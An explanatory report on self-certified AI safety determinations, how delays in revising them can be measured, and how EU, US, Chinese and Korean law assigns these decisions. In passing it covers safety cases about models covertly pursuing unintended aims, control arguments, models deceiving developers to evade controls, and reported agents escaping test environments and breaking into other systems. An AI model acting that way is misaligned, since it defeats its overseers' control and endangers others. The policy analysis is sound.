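# Self-certified safety determinations for AI models, datasets and components, and their revision

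## Self-certified safety and how delay in revising it is measured

A safety determination is a stated conclusion that an AI model, dataset or software component is safe enough for a given use, or that its risk falls below a given level. It is self-certified when the party that builds or sells the item reaches that conclusion itself, without prior approval from an authority. Much AI software is released this way. The developer runs tests, writes up the results, judges the remaining risk acceptable and releases the product. If that judgement later proves wrong, someone has to notice the error, someone has to admit it, the determination has to be revised, and the revision has to reach the product's users. The time each step takes can be measured if the relevant dates are known.

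A self-affirmation regime is a set of rules under which self-certification is enough to enter the market. The phrase echoes US food law, under which a manufacturer may affirm on its own experts' advice that an ingredient is safe. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004), the international standard for suppliers' declarations, deprecates the term "self-certification" because readers might confuse it with the work of certification bodies. It uses "declaration" instead, though the older term remains in ordinary use.

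### What a determination asserts

The 2004 standard requires a supplier to identify the object, state that it conforms, list the requirements it conforms to, date and sign the declaration with the signatory's name and function, and note any limit on the declaration's validity. The supplier may cite tests by outsiders but remains responsible for the conclusion. If the supplier delivers similar products over a period of time, the declaration must hold for each one as delivered, which is demanding for a model that its developer updates every few weeks.

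A claim that a system is safe means little unless it specifies a use and a setting. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence. The usual definition, repeated in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". For an AI system, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an argument that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a threshold, such as 0.1%, during a stated deployment window. A developer who wants a longer window needs a reassessment.

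Clymer and colleagues also sort the possible arguments into four kinds, and an argument's kind largely determines what would undermine it. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting. Better fine-tuning or better scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and memory) can make this false. A control argument fails if the monitoring and restrictions it relies on fail. A trustworthiness argument relies on good behaviour in tests, so it weakens as real use diverges from the test conditions. A deference argument, meant for much more capable systems, relies on AI advisers vouching for other AI systems, so its strength depends on how credible the advisers are.

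Published determinations can leave most of this open. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six reviewers spent about four person-months examining a document in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the document in its decision to deploy. The document did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant one laboratory or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees, and whether "the model" included memory, tools and guardrails. The reviewers drew up their own description of the deployed system, with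 eleven components, and found that DeepMind's evaluations tested only one of them, the language model at the core. They also thought the document was unusually explicit by the standards of the field, which gave them more to criticise.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that a safety case, especially one drafted by an AI, can look coherent even when the person who signs it understands little of it. They propose that the decision-maker sign a second statement claiming to understand the decision, the choice of framing, the system in its context and the safety argument well enough to decide. Assessors would check whether the signatory can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They designed such checks for a fictional robotics company but have not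 yet tried them on anyone.

A determination also needs conditions under which it lapses. Under the 2004 standard, the supplier must have procedures for re-evaluation when the design changes significantly, the underlying standards change, ownership or management changes in a relevant way, or information suggests that the object may no longer conform. The last condition is easily met, but the clause sets no deadline, so a supplier could take a year to re-evaluate and still comply. DeepMind's document extended to "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers considered this boundary informal because it wasn't based on a measurable criterion, and they worried that a case without such criteria "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings change.

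A reclassification is any change in a determination, such as a higher risk level, a withdrawal or a lost exemption. Many AI developers tie reclassification to a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which their own policy requires stronger safeguards or a new assessment. A developer that cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold may treat it as though it had. This is called precautionary classification, and it can happen without evidence of a fault.

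### Who decides, who hears of it, who can overrule

Three questions separate self-certification from its neighbours.

| Regime | Who decides | Who must hear of it | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-affirmation | The developer | Nobody | Nobody before release; afterwards an authority or court, if the law gives it the power |
| Third-party certificate | An outside body decides on the certificate, the developer on release | The developer, and any customer who asks for the certificate | The outside body can withdraw the certificate, but usually not the product |
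| Notification | The developer | An authority | The authority, but only if it has a separate power to intervene |
| Premarket approval | An authority | The same authority | The authority, by refusing; a court on appeal |

Certificates are the easiest of these to misread. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes certification as written assurance from an independent body. ISO does not issue certificates itself. The vocabulary in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines independence as freedom from another party's control or authority, and adds that a third party has no user interest in the object. Neither definition mentions fees. A consultant working under the developer's control therefore counts as part of the developer, but a laboratory that depends on the developer's fees can still be a third party. The vocabulary defines impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome,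 so a certifier could be independent while having strong commercial reasons to please the client. It defines withdrawal as the issuing body revoking its own statement. Others decide whether the product then leaves the market.

Actual proposals mix the regimes. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered US lawmakers a draft bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess the leading laboratories. The laboratories could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, an evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could not stop the model itself and would have to ask a federal judge to do so. The decision would therefore stay with the developer unless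 a judge overruled it, which could happen only where the expected harm exceeded $1 billion or 50 people killed or severely injured. In The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a company spokesperson described the bill as letting the federal government block dangerous deployments, which is accurate if "government" includes the court.

OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such a gate amounts to premarket approval only if someone other than the developer can block deployment. If the developer judges its own evaluation, the regime is still self-affirmation, with an added evaluation step. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, wanted stronger safeguards around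 such internal checks in the draft of the EU's AI Act.

### Models, datasets and components

How much a reclassification can change depends on who holds the copies. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can replace it, restrict it or switch it off for every user at once. If a model's weights (its numerical parameters) are published for anyone to download, people who have downloaded them keep a working copy whatever the developer later announces. A dataset can spread further, because other people copy it, filter it, merge it into larger collections and train models on it, and deleting the original changes none of those models. The maintainer of a software library has partial control, since it can publish a corrected version but each project that depends on the library has to install it.

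Copying also weakens the safety determination itself, because each new product is a new setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that nobody can assess an AI system's safety apart from the surrounding system, and that changes to a model invalidate evidence from before the change. A company that builds a model into its product therefore needs a new safety argument but often lacks the material to write one. Barrett and colleagues note that developers of general-purpose models do not currently give customers a safety case for the model as a component.

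### Five dates and four intervals

Software security has worked on the measurement problem for longer than AI has. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, build on a framework from 2015 that named nine dates in the life of a software vulnerability, from the introduction of the flaw to the installation of the fix. For safety determinations five are enough:

- *t*₁, the start of the fault: the day the determination became false. If it was false from the outset, this is the release date; if an update or a new use made it false, it is the date of that change.
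- *t*₂, the first credible evidence of the fault.
- *t*₃, acknowledgement by the certifier or an authority.
- *t*₄, formal reclassification.
- *t*₅, effect in use: the day the copies and dependent products have actually changed or gone.

The undetected period is *t*₂ − *t*₁, the recognition lag is *t*₃ − *t*₂, the decision lag is *t*₄ − *t*₃, and the uptake lag is *t*₅ − *t*₄. They add up to *t*₅ − *t*₁, the whole time people relied on a false determination.

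In an invented example, a company publishes the weights of a model that summarises medicine leaflets. The company certifies the model as safe for pharmacy apps, but its summaries leave out warnings about children's doses.

| Date | Event | Interval that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Release, with the false determination | |
| 14 July 2025 | A hospital group publishes a test that anyone can rerun | Undetected period: 133 days |
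| 25 August 2025 | The company acknowledges the fault | Recognition lag: 42 days |
| 20 October 2025 | The company withdraws the determination and issues a corrected model | Decision lag: 56 days |
| 18 May 2026 | Nine in ten of the known apps have switched | Uptake lag: 210 days |

The total is 441 days, nearly half of which came after the company had done everything formally required of it. If the company had hosted the model and replaced it the next day, the uptake lag would have been one day and the total 232. Some copies may never change, so uptake has to be measured to a stated share, and nine in ten is a convention. For many products, nobody has the data to measure it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy leave installation out of their calculations because each organisation has its own installation date, which is not public.

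Published figures for delay often measure different intervals. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025), a study of a large repository of Java libraries, counts from the first release that contained a flaw to the first later release without it, which includes any time before anyone knew about the flaw. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) measures the time from introduction to disclosure, and separately records whether a fix came before disclosure, after it or never. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) summarises an analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports for Python packages, which found that maintainers fixed about 41% of the flaws only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months. A delay of two months from disclosure is very different from two months from the flaw's introduction,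 so comparing figures that mix the two tells us nothing useful.

The dates may also coincide, fall out of order or be missing. A developer that finds its own fault may produce the evidence and acknowledge it on the same day, which gives a recognition lag of zero. If a developer quietly withdraws a model and explains later, the decision lag is negative. A precautionary classification has no *t*₁ unless a fault is found. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy face the same problem with patches that precede recorded attacks. They report positive and negative intervals separately because an average over both would describe neither group.

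### Why the date of first credible evidence is disputable

People will argue about *t*₂ more than the other four dates. Suppose that in the invented case a pharmacist had posted a screenshot of a missing warning on 2 May 2025, and a university had repeated the hospital group's test on 11 August. A critic of the company would count a recognition lag of 115 days, starting in May. The company might say that one test proves little until somebody replicates it, and count 14. The table gives 42. All three counts use the same facts and leave the total at 441 days. The choice of *t*₂ only moves days between the undetected period, which looks like bad luck, and the recognition lag, which looks like negligence.

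Hindsight favours the early date, because an isolated complaint seems more significant once it is known to be right. A workable rule is to use the earliest dated item that a competent reader could have checked at the time, and to list the rival dates beside it. But much of the relevant evidence is private. If the company's own testers had seen the fault in April, the public record would overstate the undetected period and understate the recognition lag.

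The security data show how much such choices can affect the results. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually dates on which someone had published attack code, which shows only that an attack is possible. After they separated the two kinds of date, the number of vulnerabilities apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. Where the patch came after exploitation, the median gap between them fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. They caught the error because they had kept the source of every date. They also treat each genuine exploitation date as an upper bound on when exploitation began, since a catalogue lists an attack only after somebody has seen it.

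The date of acknowledgement is even harder to establish from outside. Of the 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities in the data, 98% had a disclosure date and 15.7% had a dated patch. None had a public date for the report to the vendor or for the vendor's acknowledgement, so the recognition lag, arguably the most telling of the four intervals, could not be computed for any of them.

### Faults that nobody has found

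Case histories cover only false determinations that have been discovered, so they underestimate how long false determinations go undetected on average. Suppose 100 faults all start on 1 January 2025, and half take three months to surface and half take five years. Someone who collects cases at the end of 2026 finds 50 and reports an average undetected period of three months, but the true average is 31.5 months. In general, a collection that closes on date *C* includes a fault only if its undetected period is shorter than *C* − *t*₁, and that interval is short for recent products, which include most AI models.

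An unfinished lag is a milder problem than an undiscovered fault, which leaves no case to record. If a developer has acknowledged a fault but not yet acted, the decision lag is at least as long as the time elapsed so far, and the case can stay in the data as an open interval. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy treat missing patches this way, and add that the lack of a recorded patch does not prove that no patch exists.

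The other lags could be biased in either direction. Journalists and researchers write about scandals, so the collected cases probably overrepresent long, embarrassing delays, while a developer that finds and corrects a fault before outsiders notice may leave no public record. The cases also exclude determinations that were correct, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate, since ten known failures might come from twenty determinations or from twenty thousand.

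Stored records can reveal some attacks that went unnoticed at the time. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an earlier study of stored data from 11 million computers, which identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them, for 312 days on average and in one case for 30 months. The study was possible because the logs already existed, but there may be none for a model whose weights run on other people's machines.

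## What the law lets AI providers decide for themselves

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, make most initial safety decisions. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk if it serves a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties and adjusted several of them.

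### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider whose system serves an Annex III use can decide that the system is not high-risk after all. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies where the provider intends the system to do any one of four things:

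- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

The law firm Freshfields cites converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. A tool that copies dates and job titles from job applications into a table would probably qualify. If the tool also scored the applicants, it would be profiling them, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

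Commentators differ on how much the provider has to show. Freshfields says a system qualifies for the exemption if it meets at least one of the conditions. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, says the system must also avoid significant risk. The wording favours Freshfields, since the exemption "shall apply" where any condition holds. But the difference matters for a tool that sorts applications before a recruiter reads them, because its task is preparatory but may determine which applications are read at all.

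All four conditions depend on what the provider intends, so a provider might hope to avoid the high-risk class through careful wording. The European Commission tries to prevent this in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It describes classification as a self-assessment supervised by national authorities, and bases the intended purpose on everything the provider publishes, including advertisements. A provider whose sales material promotes high-risk uses cannot avoid the classification by banning those uses in its terms of service. A general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its documents present it as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses. On that reading, many AI office assistants could be classified as high-risk, at least until their providers rewrote the documentation to exclude those uses.

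Customers can also take on the duty to decide. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) points out that an employer who uses a general-purpose chatbot to sift CVs may become the provider of a high-risk system without developing anything.

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish the guidelines, but the Commission did not publish even a draft until 19 May, 106 days late. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission then extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and planned a final version by the end of the year. The Commission's page still presents the text as a draft. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the delay played a key role in speeding the Digital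 Omnibus through, after more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

### The provider's file and the public register

Before release, a provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment and register itself and the system in an EU database. It must hand over the documentation if a national authority asks for it. Nobody has to approve or even read the assessment, so the exemption is a notification regime.

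The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus, from November 2025, would have ended registration for exempted systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU's data protection bodies advised against this because they thought it would undermine accountability and public trust. Another firm, A&O Shearman, noted during the negotiations that both the Council and the Parliament had put the duty back. The final law kept it, and a recital in the official text, included in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

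However, the same law shortened the register entry. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups that wanted Parliament to reject the whole amendment, reports that the entry no longer includes the provider's reasons for exempting itself or the list of Member States where it sells the system. The entry still gives the condition the provider relies on. A researcher can therefore learn that a company considers its hiring tool "preparatory", but not why, and only authorities have the right to request the file.

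EDRi opposed the original proposal, arguing that an authority can ask for a file only if it knows the file exists. That seems right, and the procedure for overruling providers relies on the database for the same reason. The shorter entry mostly affects outsiders, who might otherwise have produced the first credible evidence of a wrong classification. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a non-public section anyway. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the rule on that section's contents still cites one of the items the Omnibus deleted.

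A wrong exemption also tends to go unnoticed. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but within 10 if someone has died and within 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that believes its system is exempt will do neither, so evidence of the mistake has to come from users, journalists or an authority's own checks.

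### Certification by internal control

Providers also certify most high-risk systems themselves. In seven of the eight Annex III areas, the Act prescribes "internal control", in which the provider checks its own quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act's requirements. No notified body (an outside assessor designated by a national authority) takes part.

The exception is biometrics, where a provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards recognised by the Commission) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. In May 2026, Data Protection Report reported that three of the planned standards were out in draft for public comment and most were still being prepared. If the standards remain unfinished, a biometrics company will have to hire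 an outside assessor, while a company that sells hiring software will still certify itself without a standard to follow.

After the assessment the provider signs a declaration of conformity, takes responsibility for it and keeps it available to authorities for ten years. A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system expires after at most four years unless the body reassesses the system. The provider's declaration has no expiry date, and the provider must keep it up to date only "as appropriate". A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them in advance. If a system becomes unsafe without being modified, the provider must correct the fault once it has reason to think there is one, but it has no fixed deadline for reassessing the whole system.

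The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without new legislation. It would have to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies exist. Osborne Clarke's text still contained the original rule as of 30 July 2026, so the Commission had not used this power by then.

Where product law lets manufacturers avoid an outside assessor by applying harmonised standards, they may also do so for a product with high-risk AI in it, provided that standards or common specifications cover the AI requirements too. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the Commission's draft, this choice does not take a product out of the high-risk class, although some companies had hoped it would.

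The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. EDRi fears that companies will describe risky systems as efficiency tools. The exception for dangerous failures limits this, because it does not depend on how the provider describes the system. Mondaq gives the example of software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance. Its provider may call it an efficiency feature, but it is a safety component because its failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or a fire.

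### How an authority overrules a provider

Each Member State has market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale. The European Commission's *Article 80* page sets out what such an authority does when it doubts an exemption:

1. It needs "sufficient reason" to consider the system high-risk. It may run its own checks and draw on the EU database.
2. It evaluates the classification against the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines.
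3. If it finds the system high-risk, it must require the provider, "without undue delay", to comply with the Act and take corrective action. The authority may set the period for this.
4. If people use the system in other countries too, it informs the Commission and the other Member States.
5. If the provider misses the deadline, it becomes liable to fines, and the authority must restrict the system, withdraw it from the national market or recall it.

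A provider can also be fined if it misclassified the system to avoid the Act's requirements. If it made an honest mistake and corrects it in time, it isn't fined for the misclassification itself. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is the lower of the two. The Omnibus extended this lower cap to "small mid-caps", which according to EDRi are companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover under €150 million.

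Few of these steps have a time limit. The Act sets no deadline for the authority to find sufficient reason or to evaluate the system, so it limits neither the recognition lag nor the decision lag. The general procedure for AI systems that present a risk, on the European Commission's *Article 79* page, gives the operator no more than 15 working days to correct a fault. Article 80 incorporates the later paragraphs of that procedure but not the one with the 15-day limit. An authority that also considered the system dangerous could presumably use the general procedure instead, though it would still have to show a breach of the Act.

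The fixed periods begin only after an authority has restricted the system. Other Member States and the Commission then have three months to object. If none objects, the restriction counts as justified, and authorities in other Member States must take appropriate steps in their own markets. If any does, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide, so a provider could lose one national market and keep selling in others for half a year.

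### General-purpose models

For general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, the burden of proof is reversed. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will.

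When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the classification stands. The Act sets no deadline for this decision. The model therefore stays in the stricter class until its provider persuades the Commission, whereas a hiring tool is exempt on its provider's own assessment until an authority finds reason to doubt it.

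The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider must then wait at least six months before asking for reassessment, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. In Osborne Clarke's text, this route is open only to providers of models that the Commission has designated, and there is no equivalent for a provider whose model entered the class through its own notification and whose first arguments failed. A successful challenge removes only the extra duties for systemic risk, and the model remains on the market throughout.

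### Later dates and a gap for existing systems

The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its recitals attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* also mentions Member States struggling to appoint enforcers.

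Systems already on sale before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under a recital, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before the deadline may keep selling units of the same type and model without further certification. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely, and an authority that found it high-risk would have no high-risk requirements to enforce. EDRi warns that companies now have a reason to release early. It is hard to guess how many will benefit, because providers that update their systems often may soon make a significant change, and the Omnibus does not define what counts as one.

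The postponement covers the sections of the Act on classification, technical requirements and providers' duties. The section on conformity assessment and registration kept its original date, as did Article 80, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 80*. Formally, an authority may already overrule an exemption, but no provider needs one until December 2027.

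### The AI Office

The Omnibus gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. In the first group, national authorities remain responsible for regulated products, critical infrastructure and some systems used by police, banks and courts. The AI Office would normally oversee a chatbot from a company that also trained the underlying model, while a national authority would oversee a similar product that a start-up built on another company's model.

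The Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, including the power to overrule an exemption. It can also demand access to a system, enter business premises, copy records, question staff, accept binding commitments and impose fines. It can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover if a company refuses to cooperate or comply. It can no longer impose fines once five years have passed since an infringement, or since the end of a continuing one. It must publish its decisions on commitments and non-compliance, so their dates should be easy to find.

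A national authority that suspects a company under the Office's supervision of breaking the rules has to ask the Office to act. The Office then has four months to announce whether it will use its powers, and must give reasons if it will not. The investigation that follows has no deadline. If a system from such a company needs an outside assessment before release, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and delegates it to a notified body, which the provider pays directly.

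### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers choose their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, but they must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce that risk, follow it, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment.

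Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk.

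*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach of California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government to verify their claims. Verification is the less developed part, since the law requires no outside audit and gives no state body the power to test a model or block its release. The report recommends that California strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic.

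Ziosi et al. add that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California, and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the developer makes the original determination.

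### Federal requests and inquiries

The US federal government has asked leading laboratories to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, according to a column in Semafor. This gives officials time to examine a model early, but it falls well short of premarket approval because nothing in the column suggests that they could refuse a release. The White House said it had discussed a framework for cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. The column plays down this secrecy because the government does not yet have a mature test to hide. That may be true, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning whether an assessment found a fault, or when.

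The Federal Trade Commission can act against a false safety claim without an AI statute, because federal law already prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry does not establish that either company broke the law. If the agency found a published safety claim deceptive, it could seek an order against the company, but no statute sets a deadline for it to reach a conclusion.

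### China and South Korea

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. A developer may carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside body. To assess the training data, human reviewers must examine a random sample of at least 4,000 items and find at least 96% acceptable. Automated checks, such as keyword filters and classifiers, must cover at least 10% of the data, with a pass rate of at least 98%.

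If 4% of the items in a dataset are bad, a random sample of 4,000 will usually estimate that share to within about 0.6 percentage points. But the threshold is lenient, because a dataset of a billion items could pass with 40 million bad ones. The sample is also likely to miss rare but serious material. If one item in 100,000 is illegal, the chance of finding even one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 4%. The automated checks cover far more data, but they find only what their filters can detect.

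The T in the standard's name marks it as recommended, but it has practical force because public services that could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, which can delay the launch. The developer's own figures are therefore used in a process close to premarket approval.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European exemption. A company must review in advance whether its system is "high-impact", a class that includes uses in health care, energy, hiring and lending. If it is unsure, it may ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm the answer, but it does not have to, so a company that is confident but wrong may never ask. The law allows administrative fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for breaches such as ignoring a corrective order, but the government promised not to impose them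 for at least the first year.

### Deciders and time limits

| Rule | Who decides first | Who is told | Who can overrule | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: exemption from high-risk status | Provider | Public EU database; non-public section for police and migration systems | National authority or AI Office | Register before release; none for the evaluation; authority may set the correction period; 3 months for objections; 6 months for a Commission decision on them |
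| EU: internal control | Provider | EU database; authorities see the declaration on request | National authority or AI Office | Incident reports in 15, 10 or 2 days; correction of a risky system in at most 15 working days; declaration kept for 10 years |
| EU: outside assessment of biometric systems | Notified body on the certificate | Its supervising authority | The notified body, on its own certificate; authorities, on the product | Certificate valid for at most 4 years |
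| EU: emergency release before assessment is complete | National authority | Commission and other Member States | Commission | 15 calendar days for objections |
| EU: systemic-risk model | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations, or Commission designation | Commission | Commission | Notify in 2 weeks; no deadline for the Commission's answer; 6 months between requests for reassessment |
| EU: national request to the AI Office | AI Office | The requesting authority | EU Court of Justice, on decisions | Reply in 4 months; 5 years to impose a fine |
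| California SB 53 | Developer | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Nobody before release; a court may impose penalties | 15 days or 24 hours for incidents; 30 days for changes to the framework; summaries every 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Public; state authorities | Nobody before release; penalties afterwards | 72 hours for incidents |
| US federal request | Developer | Federal government | Nobody, as far as is known | 30 days before release, by request |
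| US consumer protection law | Developer | Nobody in advance | Federal Trade Commission and courts | None for an inquiry |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 with filing | Developer or hired assessor | Internet regulator | Internet regulator | Assessment before launch |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Company | Ministry, if the company asks | Ministry, through corrective orders | Review before release |

Most of the short deadlines are for reports by companies, and they run from when a company discovers an incident or crosses a threshold. Authorities have few deadlines for deciding that a company was wrong, so a regulator could meet every deadline in the table and still take years to reclassify a system.

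### Powers without a record

The high-risk rules do not apply before December 2027, so no authority can yet have used Article 80 to bring a wrongly exempted system under them or fined anyone for misclassifying a system to avoid them. The AI Office cannot yet have enforced them either. New York cannot impose its penalties before January 2027. How quickly any of these powers will work is therefore unknown, and the legal texts set only maximum time limits, if any.

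Regulators already have other powers. California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties since January 2026, and at least one complaint accuses OpenAI of a breach. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

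## Arguments and models about who should certify and why revision is late

Most AI laws leave the first safety decision to the developer and set authorities few deadlines for correcting it. Some critics want a government agency to decide instead, while others prefer government-licensed private certifiers. Defenders of self-certification reply that either change would delay useful products without making them much safer.

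### The case for leaving the decision with the developer

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Lyons (2026) argues that developers know their own models better than any official could and have commercial and reputational reasons to police them. The main example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 after in-house tests showed that it could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. Anthropic gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences. No government required this. The case shows that a developer can catch a hazard before release, but it provides little evidence about how safety determinations are revised, because Anthropic had not yet released Mythos to the public as safe.

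Delay also harms people. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first beta blocker three years after Europe did, and that some experts estimate the delay led to thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed for approving harmful drugs but rarely for the deaths of patients who are waiting for approval. The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop and register a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. This exaggerates the problem, since most of those years go into research and trials rather than agency review. Still, a six-month review would take up about half of such a model's life.

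Lyons adds that an authority would have no good tests. A drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, whereas a language model can respond to a nearly unlimited range of inputs in ways its own developer cannot predict. A government certificate would therefore create a false sense of security. But a developer's certificate has the same weakness. If nobody can test a model well enough to certify it, the argument favors the developer only because the developer is faster and cheaper.

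Approval could also protect large companies from competition by start-ups, which often can't afford lawyers or wait out long delays. The essay also considers approval an unconstitutional restraint on the speech that language models produce. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) answers that a formal approval procedure would give developers enough legal safeguards even if the First Amendment protects their models.

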